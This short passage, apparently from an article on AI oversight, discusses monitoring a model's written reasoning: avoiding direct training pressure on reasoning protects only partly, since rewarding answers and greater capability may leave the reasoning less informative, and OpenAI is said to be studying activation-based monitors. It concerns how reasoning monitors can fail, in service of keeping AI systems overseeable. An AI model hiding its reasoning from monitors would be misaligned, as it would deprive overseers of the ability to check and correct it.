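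But the practice protects only against direct pressure, whether deliberate or accidental. Rewarding answers still puts indirect pressure on the reasoning, and a more capable model may need to write less of it down. If the written reasoning becomes less informative for these reasons, developers will be giving up the same amount of control to protect something less useful. OpenAI says it is investigating monitors that read activations, as well as training that encourages informative reasoning.
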